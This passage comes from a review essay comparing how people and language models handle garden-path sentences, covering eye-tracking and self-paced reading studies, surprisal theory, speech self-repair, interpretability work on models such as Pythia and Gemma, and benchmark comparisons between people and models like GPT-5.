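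The training also helped on some other reasoning tests. Qwen3-1.7B did better with the curriculum than without it on 11 of 14 benchmarks, and eight of those gains were statistically significant. The largest gain was 14.3 percentage points, on a test of multi-step deduction. Huang and colleagues did not examine hidden states, so it is unclear whether the models search forwards from the start, backwards from the goal or in some other way.

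### Networks trained to play games

Game-playing networks provide clearer evidence of lookahead that affects a choice, because the rules determine what each move leads to and researchers can work out which future moves to look for. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) examined the network in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, on tactical puzzles with a single best line of play. Activation patching showed that hidden states for the squares where future moves would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of current move. This is evidence of guidance, the last row of Sion's table.

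That work examined only one line of play at a time. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network also processes alternative lines, and that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. The number of moves varies greatly with the position.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found plans in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network had no built-in model of the game to search with. The researchers used probes to find concepts relevant to planning, traced how plans formed in the hidden states, and showed that changing those plans changed the network's behaviour. The network's planning resembled a search that runs forwards and backwards at once. The plans appeared at the same stage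 of training as the network's ability to benefit from extra computation before a move.

These networks learned tasks in which looking ahead is constantly useful, and *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* warns that chess may favour looking ahead unusually strongly. Its results show that a neural network can learn to look ahead, but they don't establish that language models do so when they write.

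Even in chess, lookahead doesn't always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the Leela experiments on "forgotten" puzzles to test whether lookahead had failed or something else had overridden it. It concludes that learned priors, the network's general preferences for certain moves, can override what lookahead finds. A wrong move therefore doesn't prove that the network never found the right one.

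## How people recover from a misread sentence

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how readers commit to an interpretation of a sentence and revise it. They mostly use garden-path sentences, whose openings suggest an interpretation that a later word rules out. A common example is "While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib". Most people first think that Anna dressed the baby, but the sentence means that Anna dressed herself while the baby played.

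### One sentence, word by word

- "While" opens a subordinate clause, so a main clause has to follow.
- "Anna" is the subject of the subordinate clause.
- "dressed" allows two continuations. Anna may dress somebody else or, if no object follows, herself.
- "the baby" could be the object of "dressed" or the subject of the main clause. Readers tend to take it as the object.
- "played" needs a subject, and the only candidate already has a role as the object of "dressed". The first reading fails here.
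- "in the crib" says where the baby played and causes no further trouble.

A comma after "dressed" would prevent the misreading. Without one, readers have to correct their first reading. *Garden-path sentences and the diversity of their (mis)representations* (Ceháková and Chromý, 2023) describes the steps, following a proposal by Fodor and Inoue. The reader attaches "played" to the sentence even though the result is ungrammatical, then looks for its subject and uses "the baby", which had been the object of "dressed". "Dressed" now has no object, so the reader has to reinterpret it as "dressed herself". A reader who stops before this last step has a subject for "played" but may still believe that Anna dressed the baby.

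Theories of parsing (working out a sentence's grammatical structure) differ on what readers have in mind when they reach "played". In a serial account, readers have built only one structure. In the best-known version, they attach each new word to the current clause whenever the grammar allows it, so they read "the baby" as an object. This predicts smooth reading up to "played" and a sharp slowdown there, because readers have no alternative ready.

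In a parallel account, readers keep several structures in mind and give more weight to the more likely ones. At "played", the weight shifts to the structure in which the baby is the subject. The slowdown should depend on how much weight that structure already had. Anything that makes the correct reading more likely in advance, such as a verb that often appears without an object, should reduce the slowdown.

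Repair accounts add a second process that starts when the first analysis fails. They fit naturally with a serial parser, but also with one that keeps a few structures at once. They predict that difficulty depends on how easily the reader can find and undo the mistake, so two equally unexpected words could cause very different amounts of difficulty. They also allow for a repair that stops halfway.

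Recovery is also harder the longer a reader has held the wrong structure. Ferreira and Henderson (1991) found that people recover easily when extra adjectives come before the misread noun, as in "While the man hunted the brown and furry deer ran into the woods". They have more trouble when the description follows the noun, as in "While the man hunted the deer that was brown and furry ran into the ...". The description in the second sentence separates "deer" from "ran", which gives the reader longer to settle on the idea that the man hunted the deer.

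### When the first reading survives

*Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger* (Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues, 2001) suggests that readers can partly repair a garden-path sentence and still keep the misreading. Researchers had long assumed that readers either repair such a sentence completely or fail to understand it. In one experiment, 36 students read sentences such as "While Bill hunted the deer ran into the woods" at their own pace and then answered "Did Bill hunt the deer?" The sentence doesn't say that he did, but they answered yes 29 per cent of the time. This fell to 11 per cent when the sentence gave "hunted" another object ("While Bill hunted the pheasant the deer ran into the woods"). When "the deer" was lengthened to "the deer that was brown and graceful", the figures were 44 and 16 per cent. Participants were about as confident in their wrong answers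 as in their right ones.

Readers can keep a misreading even after they work out the main clause. In another experiment, participants read sentences such as "As Harry chewed the brown and juicy steak fell to the floor". They answered questions about the main clause ("Did the steak fall to the floor?") correctly 88 per cent of the time, so they had found a subject for "fell". Yet they also said that Harry chewed the steak in 62 per cent of their answers.

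Much of this could be ordinary inference. If Harry was chewing and the sentence mentions a steak, he was probably chewing the steak. Participants drew the same conclusion 49 per cent of the time when the clauses came in the opposite order, an order that prevents the misreading. Christianson and colleagues therefore tested verbs like "dress", "bathe" and "shave". Without an object, these verbs describe something people do to themselves, so a reader of "The baby spit up on the bed while Anna dressed" has no reason to think that Anna dressed the baby.

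Their version of the Anna sentence began "While Anna dressed the baby that was small and cute" and ended "spit up on the bed". With verbs like "dress", participants wrongly answered yes 65.6 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent when the clauses were reversed. For verbs like "hunt", the figures were 75.0 and 49.0 per cent. The experiment had only 16 participants and 12 sentences with verbs like "dress", but the difference is large, and inference can't easily explain it. Ceháková and Chromý list later studies that found the same effect with paraphrasing and picture matching, and in other languages.

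### Good enough, or just hard?

Christianson and colleagues concluded that readers stop once they have an interpretation that seems good enough. In 2002, Ferreira and colleagues developed this into a general account in which people analyse language only as deeply as their task requires. In *Good enough processing*, Frances (2024) reviewed 21 experimental papers that tested the account directly in healthy adults, and found mixed evidence.

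One supporting experiment used the word "bank". When the context had already pointed to a river, reading the word made people more likely to think of its riverbank meaning later. When the clue came after the word, as in a sentence about a man who "headed for the bank" but had a long swim ahead of him, this effect appeared only if the task required careful reading. Readers apparently don't always revise a word's meaning when the task doesn't require it.

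In *Lingering misinterpretations of garden path sentences arise from competing syntactic representations*, Slattery, Sturt and colleagues (2013) argued instead that readers give wrong answers because they build the correct structure but fail to erase the memory of the first one. One test sentence began "After the bank manager telephoned David's mother grew worried and gave himself", followed by a number of days to reply. Readers slowed down at "himself", which doesn't match "mother" in gender, so they must have made David's mother the subject of the second clause.

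Huang and Ferreira later found the same slowdown even on trials where participants then answered the question about the misreading incorrectly. They point out that this doesn't prove readers built a complete and correct structure. A reader could slow down in the same way while holding two fragments, "the bank manager telephoned David's mother" and "David's mother grew worried", without noticing that they can't both belong to the sentence.

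People may also make more mistakes of every kind after reading garden-path sentences because the sentences are hard. Frances describes a Czech experiment whose sentences meant "Boys chased a dog and grey rodents in the attic worried a cat". Czech word order can put "a cat" straight after "a dog and", so readers first think that the boys chased both animals. Readers of these sentences gave more wrong answers about that misreading, but also about things that no reading of the sentence supports. Some wrong answers may therefore come from general confusion rather than from readers keeping their first reading. Frances suggests instead that readers of complex sentences may come to accept several interpretations, including ungrammatical ones.

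General confusion can't fully explain the English results, because participants answered questions about the main clause well. But if wrong answers come from an unfinished repair, people who answer correctly should spend longer on the words that reveal the mistake, because they do extra work to complete the repair. They did not spend longer in another experiment that Frances reviews, which used sentences like those about Anna and the deer.

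Readers may not all recover equally well. In four Czech experiments, Ceháková and Chromý asked open questions as well as yes-or-no ones, so that participants could reveal interpretations the researchers had not thought of. In most cases, participants built a coherent and correct reading. Sometimes they kept incompatible interpretations of different parts of the sentence, or formed no coherent reading at all. Recovery also depends on the kind of sentence. Across earlier experiments, people correctly rejected the misreading about 80 per cent of the time after a sentence that began "The publisher called up the editor and the author refused", but only about 20 per cent of the time after "The player tossed the ball interfered with the other team".

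### Why readers look back

Human readers can return to an earlier word and process it again, whereas a language model's hidden states for earlier words stay fixed. Inhoff, Kim and Radach (2019), in *Regressions during Reading*, report that between 5 and 20 per cent of readers' eye movements go backwards. Most of these are short and either correct a poor landing position or return to a skipped word. The longer ones seem to help with comprehension, and researchers have three main ideas about how.

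The prevailing explanation is that readers look back to process the text again. In one experiment, researchers replaced a word such as "driver" with "dancer" while the reader's eyes were moving back to it. In a later test, readers chose a meaning related to the replacement 68 per cent of the time if they had looked at it, and a meaning related to the original 70 per cent of the time if they had not looked back. Those who looked back evidently read the word again and updated what they remembered. In other experiments, people understood garden-path sentences better if the earlier text was still readable when they looked back.

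Looking back may also just give readers more time to think. In garden-path sentences, readers don't consistently look back at the phrase they misread. A third possibility is that moving the eyes helps people remember. Readers sometimes look back at the place where a word was after it has disappeared from the screen.

Readers often don't look back at all after misreading a sentence. In one study of garden-path sentences, they looked back from the point of breakdown on only about 25 per cent of trials. They may often be able to correct the mistake from memory. Readers who had taken "bank" in the wrong sense spent longer on the words that followed. They were more likely to look back after "tear", whose two meanings are pronounced differently. One explanation, cited by Inhoff and colleagues, is that remembering the word's sound is enough to retrieve the other meaning of "bank", but not of "tear".

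### Surprisal and the theory that it explains everything

The surprisal of a word w is the negative logarithm of its probability given the words before it:

surprisal(w) = −log₂ P(w | earlier words)

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. According to surprisal theory, the time a reader takes to process a word rises in proportion to its surprisal. In the theory's strongest form, surprisal explains all or nearly all reading difficulty, including the difficulty of garden-path sentences, without a separate repair process.

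A calculation with invented numbers shows why this is plausible. Suppose that after "While Anna dressed the baby", a reader gives a probability of 0.95 to the structure in which the baby is the object and 0.05 to the one in which it is the subject. "Played" can't come next in the first structure and has a probability of 0.04 in the second, so its overall probability is 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002, a surprisal of 9.0 bits. With a comma after "dressed", only the second structure is possible, and the surprisal is −log₂ 0.04, or 4.6 bits. The difference of 4.3 bits is −log₂ 0.05, which measures how unlikely the reader had thought the correct structure was. On a parallel account, surprisal therefore includes the difficulty of changing one's mind about the structure.

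Researchers can't observe the probabilities in a reader's head, so they use those from language models. In *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*, Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024) tested the theory on 2,000 people, who pressed a key to reveal each word. The researchers used ordinary sentences to estimate how much reading time each bit of surprisal adds, then applied that rate to garden-path sentences. Surprisal correctly predicted that people would slow down, but they slowed down far more than it predicted.

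*Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) gives a simplified version of the calculation for the hardest type of sentence. Based on GPT-2's probabilities, the critical words were about 4 bits more surprising in the ambiguous version than in the clear one. At about 2 milliseconds of reading time per bit, this predicts that readers will slow down by about 8 milliseconds. They actually slowed down by over 300 milliseconds.

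### A test with eye movements

When people press a key to see each word, they can't look back, and the measurement combines different kinds of difficulty in a single number. Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore recorded the eye movements of 368 people as they read whole sentences, in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*. The main results come from three types of garden-path sentence. Adding the bracketed words or comma in the examples below makes each sentence clear from the start.

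- The suspect showed (that) the file deserves further investigation.
- Because the suspect changed(,) the file deserves further investigation.
- The suspect (who was) sent the file deserves further investigation.

In each, "deserves" rules out the first reading. The researchers compared how people read this word and the next in the ambiguous and clear versions. They obtained 409 sets of surprisal estimates from language models of many designs and sizes, including transformers with up to 12 billion parameters, models trained on explicit grammatical structure and models with limited memory. As in the earlier study, they estimated the effect of surprisal from ordinary sentences, this time taken from news and fiction.

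They analyzed the times when readers moved forward from a word separately from the times when readers looked back. When readers moved forward, they had spent 17 milliseconds longer on the critical word in the ambiguous version. The prediction from GPT-2's surprisal was 12 milliseconds, well within the uncertainty of the human estimate (6 to 27). When readers looked back, the predictions were far off. The table shows how much each measure rose in the ambiguous version, averaged over the three types. For the backward measures, it gives the largest prediction from any model.

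| Measure | Critical word: people | Critical word: predicted | Next word: people | Next word: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the word before moving forward | 17 ms | 12 ms | 16 ms | 12 ms |
| Rate of looking back | 92% | 8% | 102% | 21% |
| Time from reaching the word to moving past it, when readers looked back | 313 ms | 29 ms | 584 ms | 29 ms |

GPT-2's predictions fit forward reading with one clear exception. In sentences like the one about the suspect who was sent the file, people spent 33 milliseconds longer on the word after the critical one, three times the increase GPT-2 predicted.

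Could a model with different probabilities explain the rereading? Timkey and colleagues calculated how surprising the words would have to be. They took the highest plausible effect of surprisal on rereading time, 12.4 milliseconds per bit, and the lower end of the range for the human slowdown at the word after the critical one, which they put at 419 milliseconds in this calculation and 441 elsewhere. Even with the smaller figure, the required difference in surprisal is

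419 ÷ 12.4 ≈ 34 bits

The word would have to be about 17 billion times less probable in the ambiguous version than in the clear one. The highest surprisal the model with this rate gave any word in the experiment was 25 bits. Even if a word had that surprisal in the ambiguous sentence and was perfectly predictable in the clear one, the predicted slowdown would be 25 × 12.4 = 310 milliseconds, which is still too small.

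The calculation assumes that each additional bit of surprisal adds the same amount of time. If highly surprising words took disproportionately long, the theory might still hold. To check this, the researchers compared words to which GPT-2 assigned equal surprisal in ordinary sentences and in ambiguous garden-path sentences. For words with a surprisal of 12 to 15 bits, the rereading measure averaged 802 milliseconds in the ordinary sentences and 1,840 in the garden-path sentences, a difference that surprisal alone cannot explain.

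Larger language models trained on more text did not help, because they predicted smaller garden-path effects. Timkey and colleagues conclude that surprisal accounts for routine reading but not for the extra time readers spend detecting and correcting a mistake, which they do only on some trials. That fits a repair account better than a purely parallel one. When readers moved forward, they may have revised their interpretation with little effort, had the right one all along or failed to notice the problem. Forward reading times alone can't distinguish between these possibilities.

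### Three attempts to close the gap

Surprisal theory is about people's expectations, which may differ from a language model's probabilities. In *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) asked whether any model could match human reading times through surprisal alone. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on garden-path sentences so that its surprisal predicted how long people took to read them. They then tested it on sentences with different critical words and different ambiguous verbs.

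Before this training, the smallest GPT-2 captured 7 to 19 per cent of the human slowdown at the word after the critical one, depending on the type of sentence. Afterwards, it captured 73 to 83 per cent. Training on one type also improved predictions for the others, and the model became better at predicting reading times for ordinary text. The method can't reproduce every effect, since the best model captured only 22 per cent of a difficulty that most theorists attribute to memory rather than prediction.

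This shows that a model's failure doesn't by itself refute surprisal theory. But the successful model learned its probabilities partly from the reading times it was supposed to explain. It also became worse at predicting text, with perplexity on one set of stories rising from 53 to 80. Its higher surprisal could therefore partly reflect the time readers spend repairing a misreading. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that if researchers may train a model in any way they like, perhaps some model will fit any pattern of reading times, and no evidence could then count against the theory. Their data also came from key presses, so they did not test the rereading that ordinary models fail to predict.

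A second possible explanation is that language models keep track of more possible structures than people do. A reader who has dropped the correct structure should find "played" much more surprising than a model that has kept it. Timkey and colleagues tested this in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* with models that predict each word from explicit grammatical structures. They varied how many structures a model could keep, from 1 to 1,000. Keeping fewer structures generally increased the predicted slowdown, with the largest effects at roughly 2 to 10. With only one structure, the models parsed even the clear sentences so badly that the difference between clear and ambiguous sentences shrank.

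At every setting, the predicted slowdown remained far below the human one, even when the researchers forced the models into the misreading by removing every structure that fitted the correct reading. The models still gave the critical word too high a probability, although it was ungrammatical in every remaining structure. In these models, limits on how many structures people can track therefore can't account for the full human slowdown.

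The third proposal replaces surprisal with another measure of changing one's mind. In the example with invented numbers, the 9.0 bits at "played" consist of 4.3 bits for the change of structure and 4.6 for the choice of that particular word (the parts don't quite add up because of rounding). Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, measure only the change in structure. They trained a parser to assign probabilities to all possible structures of a sentence when it has seen only the first few words. If q(y) is the probability of structure y before the new word and p(y) is its probability afterwards, the size of the update is

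D = 1/(α − 1) × log Σ p(y) × [p(y)/q(y)]^(α − 1)

The sum runs over all structures. The parameter α determines how much D depends on the most probable structures, and as α approaches 1, D approaches the standard measure of belief change that gave the 4.3 bits.

The list about the suspect gives the three types of garden-path sentence from easiest to hardest for people. Of the measures tested, only Zhou and colleagues' update measure reproduced this order. Ordinary surprisal was about the same for the hardest type as for the easiest. But the update measure still predicted too small a slowdown, and it was no better than the alternatives at explaining why some sentences of the same type are harder than others. A high α worked best, which suggests that readers respond mainly to changes in their leading interpretations.

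Expectations matter even if surprisal from language models doesn't capture them fully. *Cloze, Frequency, Surprisal, or Plausibility?* (Ceháková and Chromý, 2026) compared several predictors across 11 types of Czech sentence. Cloze probability was the best predictor. Researchers measure it by asking people to continue an unfinished sentence and counting how many choose each continuation. It predicted both how long readers took and whether they gave up the misreading. Surprisal had weaker and less consistent effects.

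### How speakers plan and correct themselves

Reading experiments test how people revise their interpretation of someone else's words. Speaking is a closer parallel to text generation, because speakers produce words in order and can't take them back. They sometimes have to prepare a word before saying the word before it, as a model does when it chooses between "a" and "an".

How far ahead speakers plan depends on what they are planning. Meyer (1996), in *Lexical Access in Phrase and Sentence Production*, had people name two pictured objects in one phrase while they heard a distracting word. A word related in meaning to either object delayed the start of speech, so speakers had begun to select both nouns before they spoke. A word that sounded like the first noun let them start sooner, but one that sounded like the second did not, so they had apparently chosen the second noun before preparing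 its sound.

Speakers also seem to plan the first phrase more fully than the rest of the sentence. Smith and Wheeldon (1999), in *High Level Processing Scope in Spoken Sentence Production*, asked people to describe moving pictures. The speakers took longer to begin sentences like "The dog and the kite move above the house" than sentences like "The dog moves above the kite and the house", which have the same nouns but open with a shorter phrase.

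This range varies with time pressure. In *How Incremental Is Language Production?*, Ferreira and Swets (2002) asked people to say the answers to sums, sometimes in a sentence that put the answer at the end. Without time pressure, harder sums delayed the start of speech but didn't slow the speech itself, so speakers had done most of the calculation before they started talking. With a deadline, harder sums both delayed the start and slowed the speech, because people started talking before they had worked out the answer.

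Slips of the tongue show how late speakers can make some choices. Fromkin (1971), in *The Non-Anomalous Nature of Anomalous Utterances*, recorded a speaker who meant to say "a current argument" but said "an arrent curgument". The article fit "arrent", not the intended "current", so the speaker must have chosen it after the sounds had shifted, or changed it to match.

Levelt (1983), in *Monitoring and Self-Repair in Speech*, analysed 959 spontaneous corrections that Dutch speakers made to their own speech while describing patterns of coloured dots. Typically, the speaker notices a problem and stops, hesitates or says something like "uh", and then makes the correction. Levelt found that speakers stop soon after they detect a problem, although they tend to finish the current word if it is correct. They also detect mistakes more often near the end of a phrase.

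Levelt proposed that a spoken correction sounds right if the speaker could have joined it to the original words with "or". "Did the nurse, uh, the doctor call?" works because "Did the nurse or the doctor call?" is grammatical. Speakers therefore keep track of the structure of the abandoned phrase and build the correction on it.

Speakers sometimes stop partway through a wrong word, as in "to the ye-, to the orange node". Levelt argued that people monitor both their inner speech and what they hear themselves say, using the same system they use to understand others. They can therefore catch some errors before saying them aloud, and a listener may notice only a pause or an "uh". An autoregressive model has no delay between choosing a token and adding it to the text in which it could catch an error, unless its developers build in a separate check.

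Later work questions whether speakers stop as soon as they detect an error. *Theories of Monitoring and the Timing of Repairs in Spontaneous Speech* (Blackmer and Mitton, 1991) found that some corrections follow the interruption without a pause, which leaves no time to plan them after stopping. *How Speakers Interrupt Themselves in Managing Problems in Speaking* (Seyfeddinipur, Kita and Indefrey, 2008) measured the gap between interruption and correction in 448 repairs. It concluded that speakers tend to stop when the correction is ready, not when they first notice the problem, so they may keep talking after they know they will have to correct what they are saying.

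## How language models read misleading sentences

When a language model reading "While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib" reaches "played", it can't change its hidden states for "the baby", so any correction has to happen at "played" or later. To find out what models do then, researchers have traced both readings of "the baby" through the network and asked models questions about the finished sentence.

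### Two readings at once

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, traced which internal features lead a model to one reading of a garden-path sentence or the other. They studied Pythia-70M, a very small model, and Gemma-2-2B. One test sentence began "After the politician signed the bill". If "the bill" is the object of "signed", a comma can follow, but if it is the subject of the main clause, a verb such as "was" should follow. Pythia gave the comma a higher probability, so it favoured the misreading, as people do.

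The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find the features that most influenced this preference. Many features in the early layers responded to a single word, such as "the". These features shifted the preference even though such a word favours neither reading, so the model's choice rests partly on shallow cues. Later layers had features for subjects, objects and the ends of subordinate clauses.

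To test whether Pythia used the grammatical features, Hanna and Mueller strengthened the subject features at "bill" and switched off the object features there. They also moved the end-of-clause signal from "bill" back to "signed". Pythia then gave "was" the higher probability. Changing the same number of randomly chosen features had no effect.

On the unaltered openings, more than half of the features for each reading were active. A probe trained to identify grammatical relations also gave both structures a substantial probability in every layer except the last, where it worked poorly. This resembles the parallel account of human parsing. But representing both readings doesn't fully explain why garden paths surprise models less than people, because Timkey and colleagues found that the gap remains when a model tracks fewer structures. Hanna and Mueller leave open whether a model that represents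 both readings also detects the conflict between them.

### Neither repair nor reanalysis

Hanna and Mueller then asked the models questions about complete sentences. After "The boy fed the chicken smiled", for example, the answer to "Did the boy smile?" is yes and the answer to "Did the boy feed the chicken?" is no, because somebody else fed the chicken to him. Half of the correct answers were yes and half were no, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 50 per cent, which is exactly what Pythia scored. Gemma scored 70.9 per cent on sentences like the one about the politician and 83.3 per cent on an easier type.

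They distinguished two ways Gemma might reach its answers. In repair, it would go back to the subject and object features it had already computed, using some and ignoring others. In reanalysis, which they defined more narrowly than most researchers do, it would disregard those features and work out the structure again from the words.

Gemma did not clearly do either. The features behind its answers had almost no overlap with those behind its choice of continuation (0.2 per cent for the politician type and none for the easier one). Strengthening or suppressing the earlier grammatical features barely changed its accuracy, which is evidence against repair. But the most influential features in the question task were not new grammatical ones either. Many promoted "yes" or "no", including some usually active on phrases such as "Of course".

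This conclusion depends on how completely the researchers had identified the relevant features. They measured this by faithfulness, which is 1 if the selected features (the circuit) reproduce the full model's preference when everything else is switched off. Pythia's circuit for the easier type scored 0.20, so it reproduced only a fifth of the preference. Its circuit for the politician type scored 3.48, exaggerating the preference more than threefold, presumably because it lacked features that pull the other way. A score near 1 would have required many hundreds of features in Pythia and over a thousand in Gemma. Two circuits this incomplete might not overlap even if the tasks share a lot of computation. The interventions are better evidence, but they also cover only features the researchers had found and labelled.

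Sparse autoencoders may also be poor at detecting structure that extends over several words. *Priors in Time* (2025) examined Gemma-2-2B on sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb. When it grouped words by the similarity of their autoencoder features, the groups matched the misreading. It then separated the part of each hidden state that is predictable from earlier words from the part that is new. Similarities in the predictable part matched the correct reading. The paper did not test whether the model uses this information, but Gemma may well have grammatical information that Hanna and Mueller's tools missed.

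### The abandoned reading in larger models

*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) tested 24 open models with up to 70 billion parameters to see whether misreading a sentence affects the text that follows it. People who have just read a garden-path sentence are slightly more likely to give the next verb an object, as if the abandoned structure were still active.

Ding's models read "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" and then a new opening about a nurse. He measured how strongly they preferred to make "the baby" an object:

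L = log P(While the nurse washed the baby,) − log P(While the nurse washed, the baby)

A simple comparison with a version that has a comma after "hunted" would be misleading, because a model might just learn from the first sentence to leave out commas. Ding therefore also used "slept", which can't take an object, and calculated

effect = [L(hunted) − L(slept)] − [L(hunted,) − L(slept,)]

The commas in the second bracket mark the versions with a comma after the verb. The part of the effect that remains occurs only when the comma is missing and the verb could take an object, which are the conditions for the misreading.

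The effect averaged 0.72 across 22 models, which roughly doubles the odds of an object. This is about three quarters of the effect of a sentence in which the man actually hunts the deer. Ding also tested "they" in place of "the deer" and found that about two thirds of the effect required a noun phrase that could be an object.

He then used activation patching on nine models to find where this influence came from. Replacing the hidden states for "the deer" with those from the comma version left 37 per cent of the effect on average. In the two largest models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it left about 1 per cent, though the uncertainty extends to about 20 per cent. Replacing the states for "ran into the woods" left the effect largely intact. When processing later text, the models were therefore still using states they had computed before the misreading failed.

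The states for "ran into the woods" instead made a second garden-path sentence less surprising, especially when the first had been very surprising. So the models do compute something about the corrected structure, but they also keep the old analysis available. Explicit corrections have the same limitation. After "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday", "Thursday" still influenced the predictions of eight of the nine models tested.

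In Ding's results, the sentences with the strongest effect on later text were not the ones that produced the most wrong answers, so the results don't support attributing a model's wrong answers to these leftover states.

### People and 31 models on the same questions

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, asked people and 31 models about four types of garden-path sentence:

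- **Object or subject:** "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." Did the man hunt the deer?
- **Noun or verb:** "The complex houses married soldiers." Are there complex houses?
- **Object or clause:** "The policeman saw the lights were off." Did the policeman see the lights?
- **Reduced relative:** "The chef hired last month worked overtime." Did the chef hire someone?

The researchers counted "no" as the correct answer to all four. People averaged 25.8 per cent across the types. GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, averaged 46.8 per cent at low reasoning effort, and OpenAI's o3 averaged 66.5 per cent. On three other kinds of difficult sentence, such as those with nested clauses, GPT-5 scored 93.7 per cent. The researchers suggest that those sentences mainly strain memory, which models have plenty of, while a garden-path sentence requires discarding a wrong interpretation.

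The table compares GPT-5's scores on the ambiguous sentences with its scores on reworded versions that don't invite the misreading.

| Type | People, ambiguous | GPT-5 low effort, ambiguous | GPT-5 low effort, clear | GPT-5 high effort, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object or subject | 13.3% | 32% | 27% | 87% |
| Noun or verb | 18.5% | 45% | 80% | 81% |
| Object or clause | 29.7% | 45% | 53% | 92% |
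| Reduced relative | 41.7% | 65% | 98% | 94% |

High reasoning effort raised GPT-5's scores on the ambiguous sentences by 29 to 55 percentage points, but reasoning lowered the scores of several smaller models. Qwen3-0.6B lost between 28 and 51 points on every type, and DeepSeek's 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models lost between 17 and 33. Qwen3-8B gained 17 points on the policeman type and 23 on the chef type, but lost 27 on the deer type and 19 on the complex houses type.

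### How many wrong answers come from misreading?

Guessing on these questions would score about 50 per cent, and always answering "yes" would score zero. People scored well below 50 per cent, so they must have leaned towards "yes" or run out of time, which also counted as an error. A misreading would cause a lean towards "yes", but so would a habit of agreeing with the question.

The clear versions help separate misreading from ordinary inference. For the deer type, people scored only 19.1 per cent on "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", which gives no reason to misparse it. GPT-5 at low effort did slightly worse on the clear version than on the ambiguous one. Most of the wrong answers on this type therefore need an explanation other than misreading, and inference is a good candidate, since a man hunting near a deer is probably hunting it. The policeman question has a similar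 problem, because someone who sees that the lights are off has arguably seen the lights. The other two types give better evidence of misreading, because GPT-5 scored 35 and 33 points higher on their clear versions.

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) concede in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, an earlier study of the deer type, that the accurate answer to the question about the misreading is "Not necessarily". People correctly answered 95.4 per cent of simple questions, such as whether the deer ran into the woods, but only 37.0 per cent of questions about the misreading. The answer to the simple questions was "yes", so a bias towards agreeing could account for much of the gap.

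A fixed tendency to say "yes" can't account for everything, though. People answered more accurately when the noun was an unlikely object, as in "While the man hunted the child ran into the woods". The garden-path structure made the biggest difference with verbs such as "wash", which make sense without an object. Many models showed both patterns, and a tendency to say "yes" would produce neither. The researchers also asked models to split each sentence into two, which avoids yes-or-no answers. Every model they scored did this less well with garden-path sentences, and some produced the equivalent of "The man hunted the deer".

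Gemma looks more capable on Hanna and Mueller's balanced questions, but this may be partly because the overall score averages "yes" and "no" questions. A model that got every "yes" question and 42 per cent of the "no" questions right would also score about 71 per cent overall.

People and models also read the sentences under different conditions, which weakens the comparison between them. In both of Amouyal and colleagues' studies, participants saw each word for 0.4 seconds, couldn't look back, and had five seconds to answer. The models had the whole sentence and the question available throughout, along with a few solved examples. *Processing Information During Regressions* describes an experiment by Schotter and colleagues in which each word turned into a row of x's once the reader had moved past it. This reduced comprehension of both garden-path and ordinary sentences. Ceháková and Chromý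 displayed whole sentences in one of their experiments because many people rely on rereading to correct a misparse. At low effort, GPT-5's lead over people may therefore reflect the display as much as reading ability.

### Is written reasoning a kind of rereading?

People sometimes look back when a word reveals that they have misread a sentence. A model could get a similar benefit by writing the sentence out again in its reasoning, since the hidden states for the second copy can draw on all of the first. *PARTREP* (2026), which develops a method for repeating only the most useful parts of a prompt, calls these second occurrences "echoes".

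*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) compared giving seven models each prompt once and twice. When the models answered without reasoning, repetition significantly raised accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly lowered it in none. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy at finding the 25th name in a list of 50 rose from 21 to 97 per cent. Adding full stops to make the prompt equally long didn't help, so the models needed the repeated words and not just more positions to compute in. The gains were larger when the answer options came before the question, because in a single copy the model processes the options without access to the question.

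When the models reasoned step by step, repeating the prompt made a significant difference in only 6 of 28 comparisons, and 5 of those were improvements. Leviathan and colleagues expected this, because reasoning often begins by restating the prompt. This is the best evidence that written reasoning partly substitutes for rereading, although none of their tasks used garden-path sentences.

Rereading a sentence or reasoning about it doesn't always correct a misreading. *Does Local Coherence Lead to Targeted Regressions and Illusions of Grammaticality?* describes eye-tracking experiments in which Christianson and colleagues found that people mostly reread to confirm their interpretation, and often still misunderstood the sentence. Small models that lose accuracy when they reason might be doing something similar if they paraphrase the sentence incorrectly and then rely on the paraphrase, but accuracy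 scores alone can't confirm this. Human readers wouldn't face quite the same risk, because when they look back they see the original words rather than their own paraphrase.

A model also has less need to go back, because it can attend to every earlier word at each step. A second copy leaves the old hidden states in place, and Ding's results suggest that those states could keep influencing the text even after the model has written out the correct reading. People's misreadings linger too, so models and people may differ more in mechanism than in outcome.

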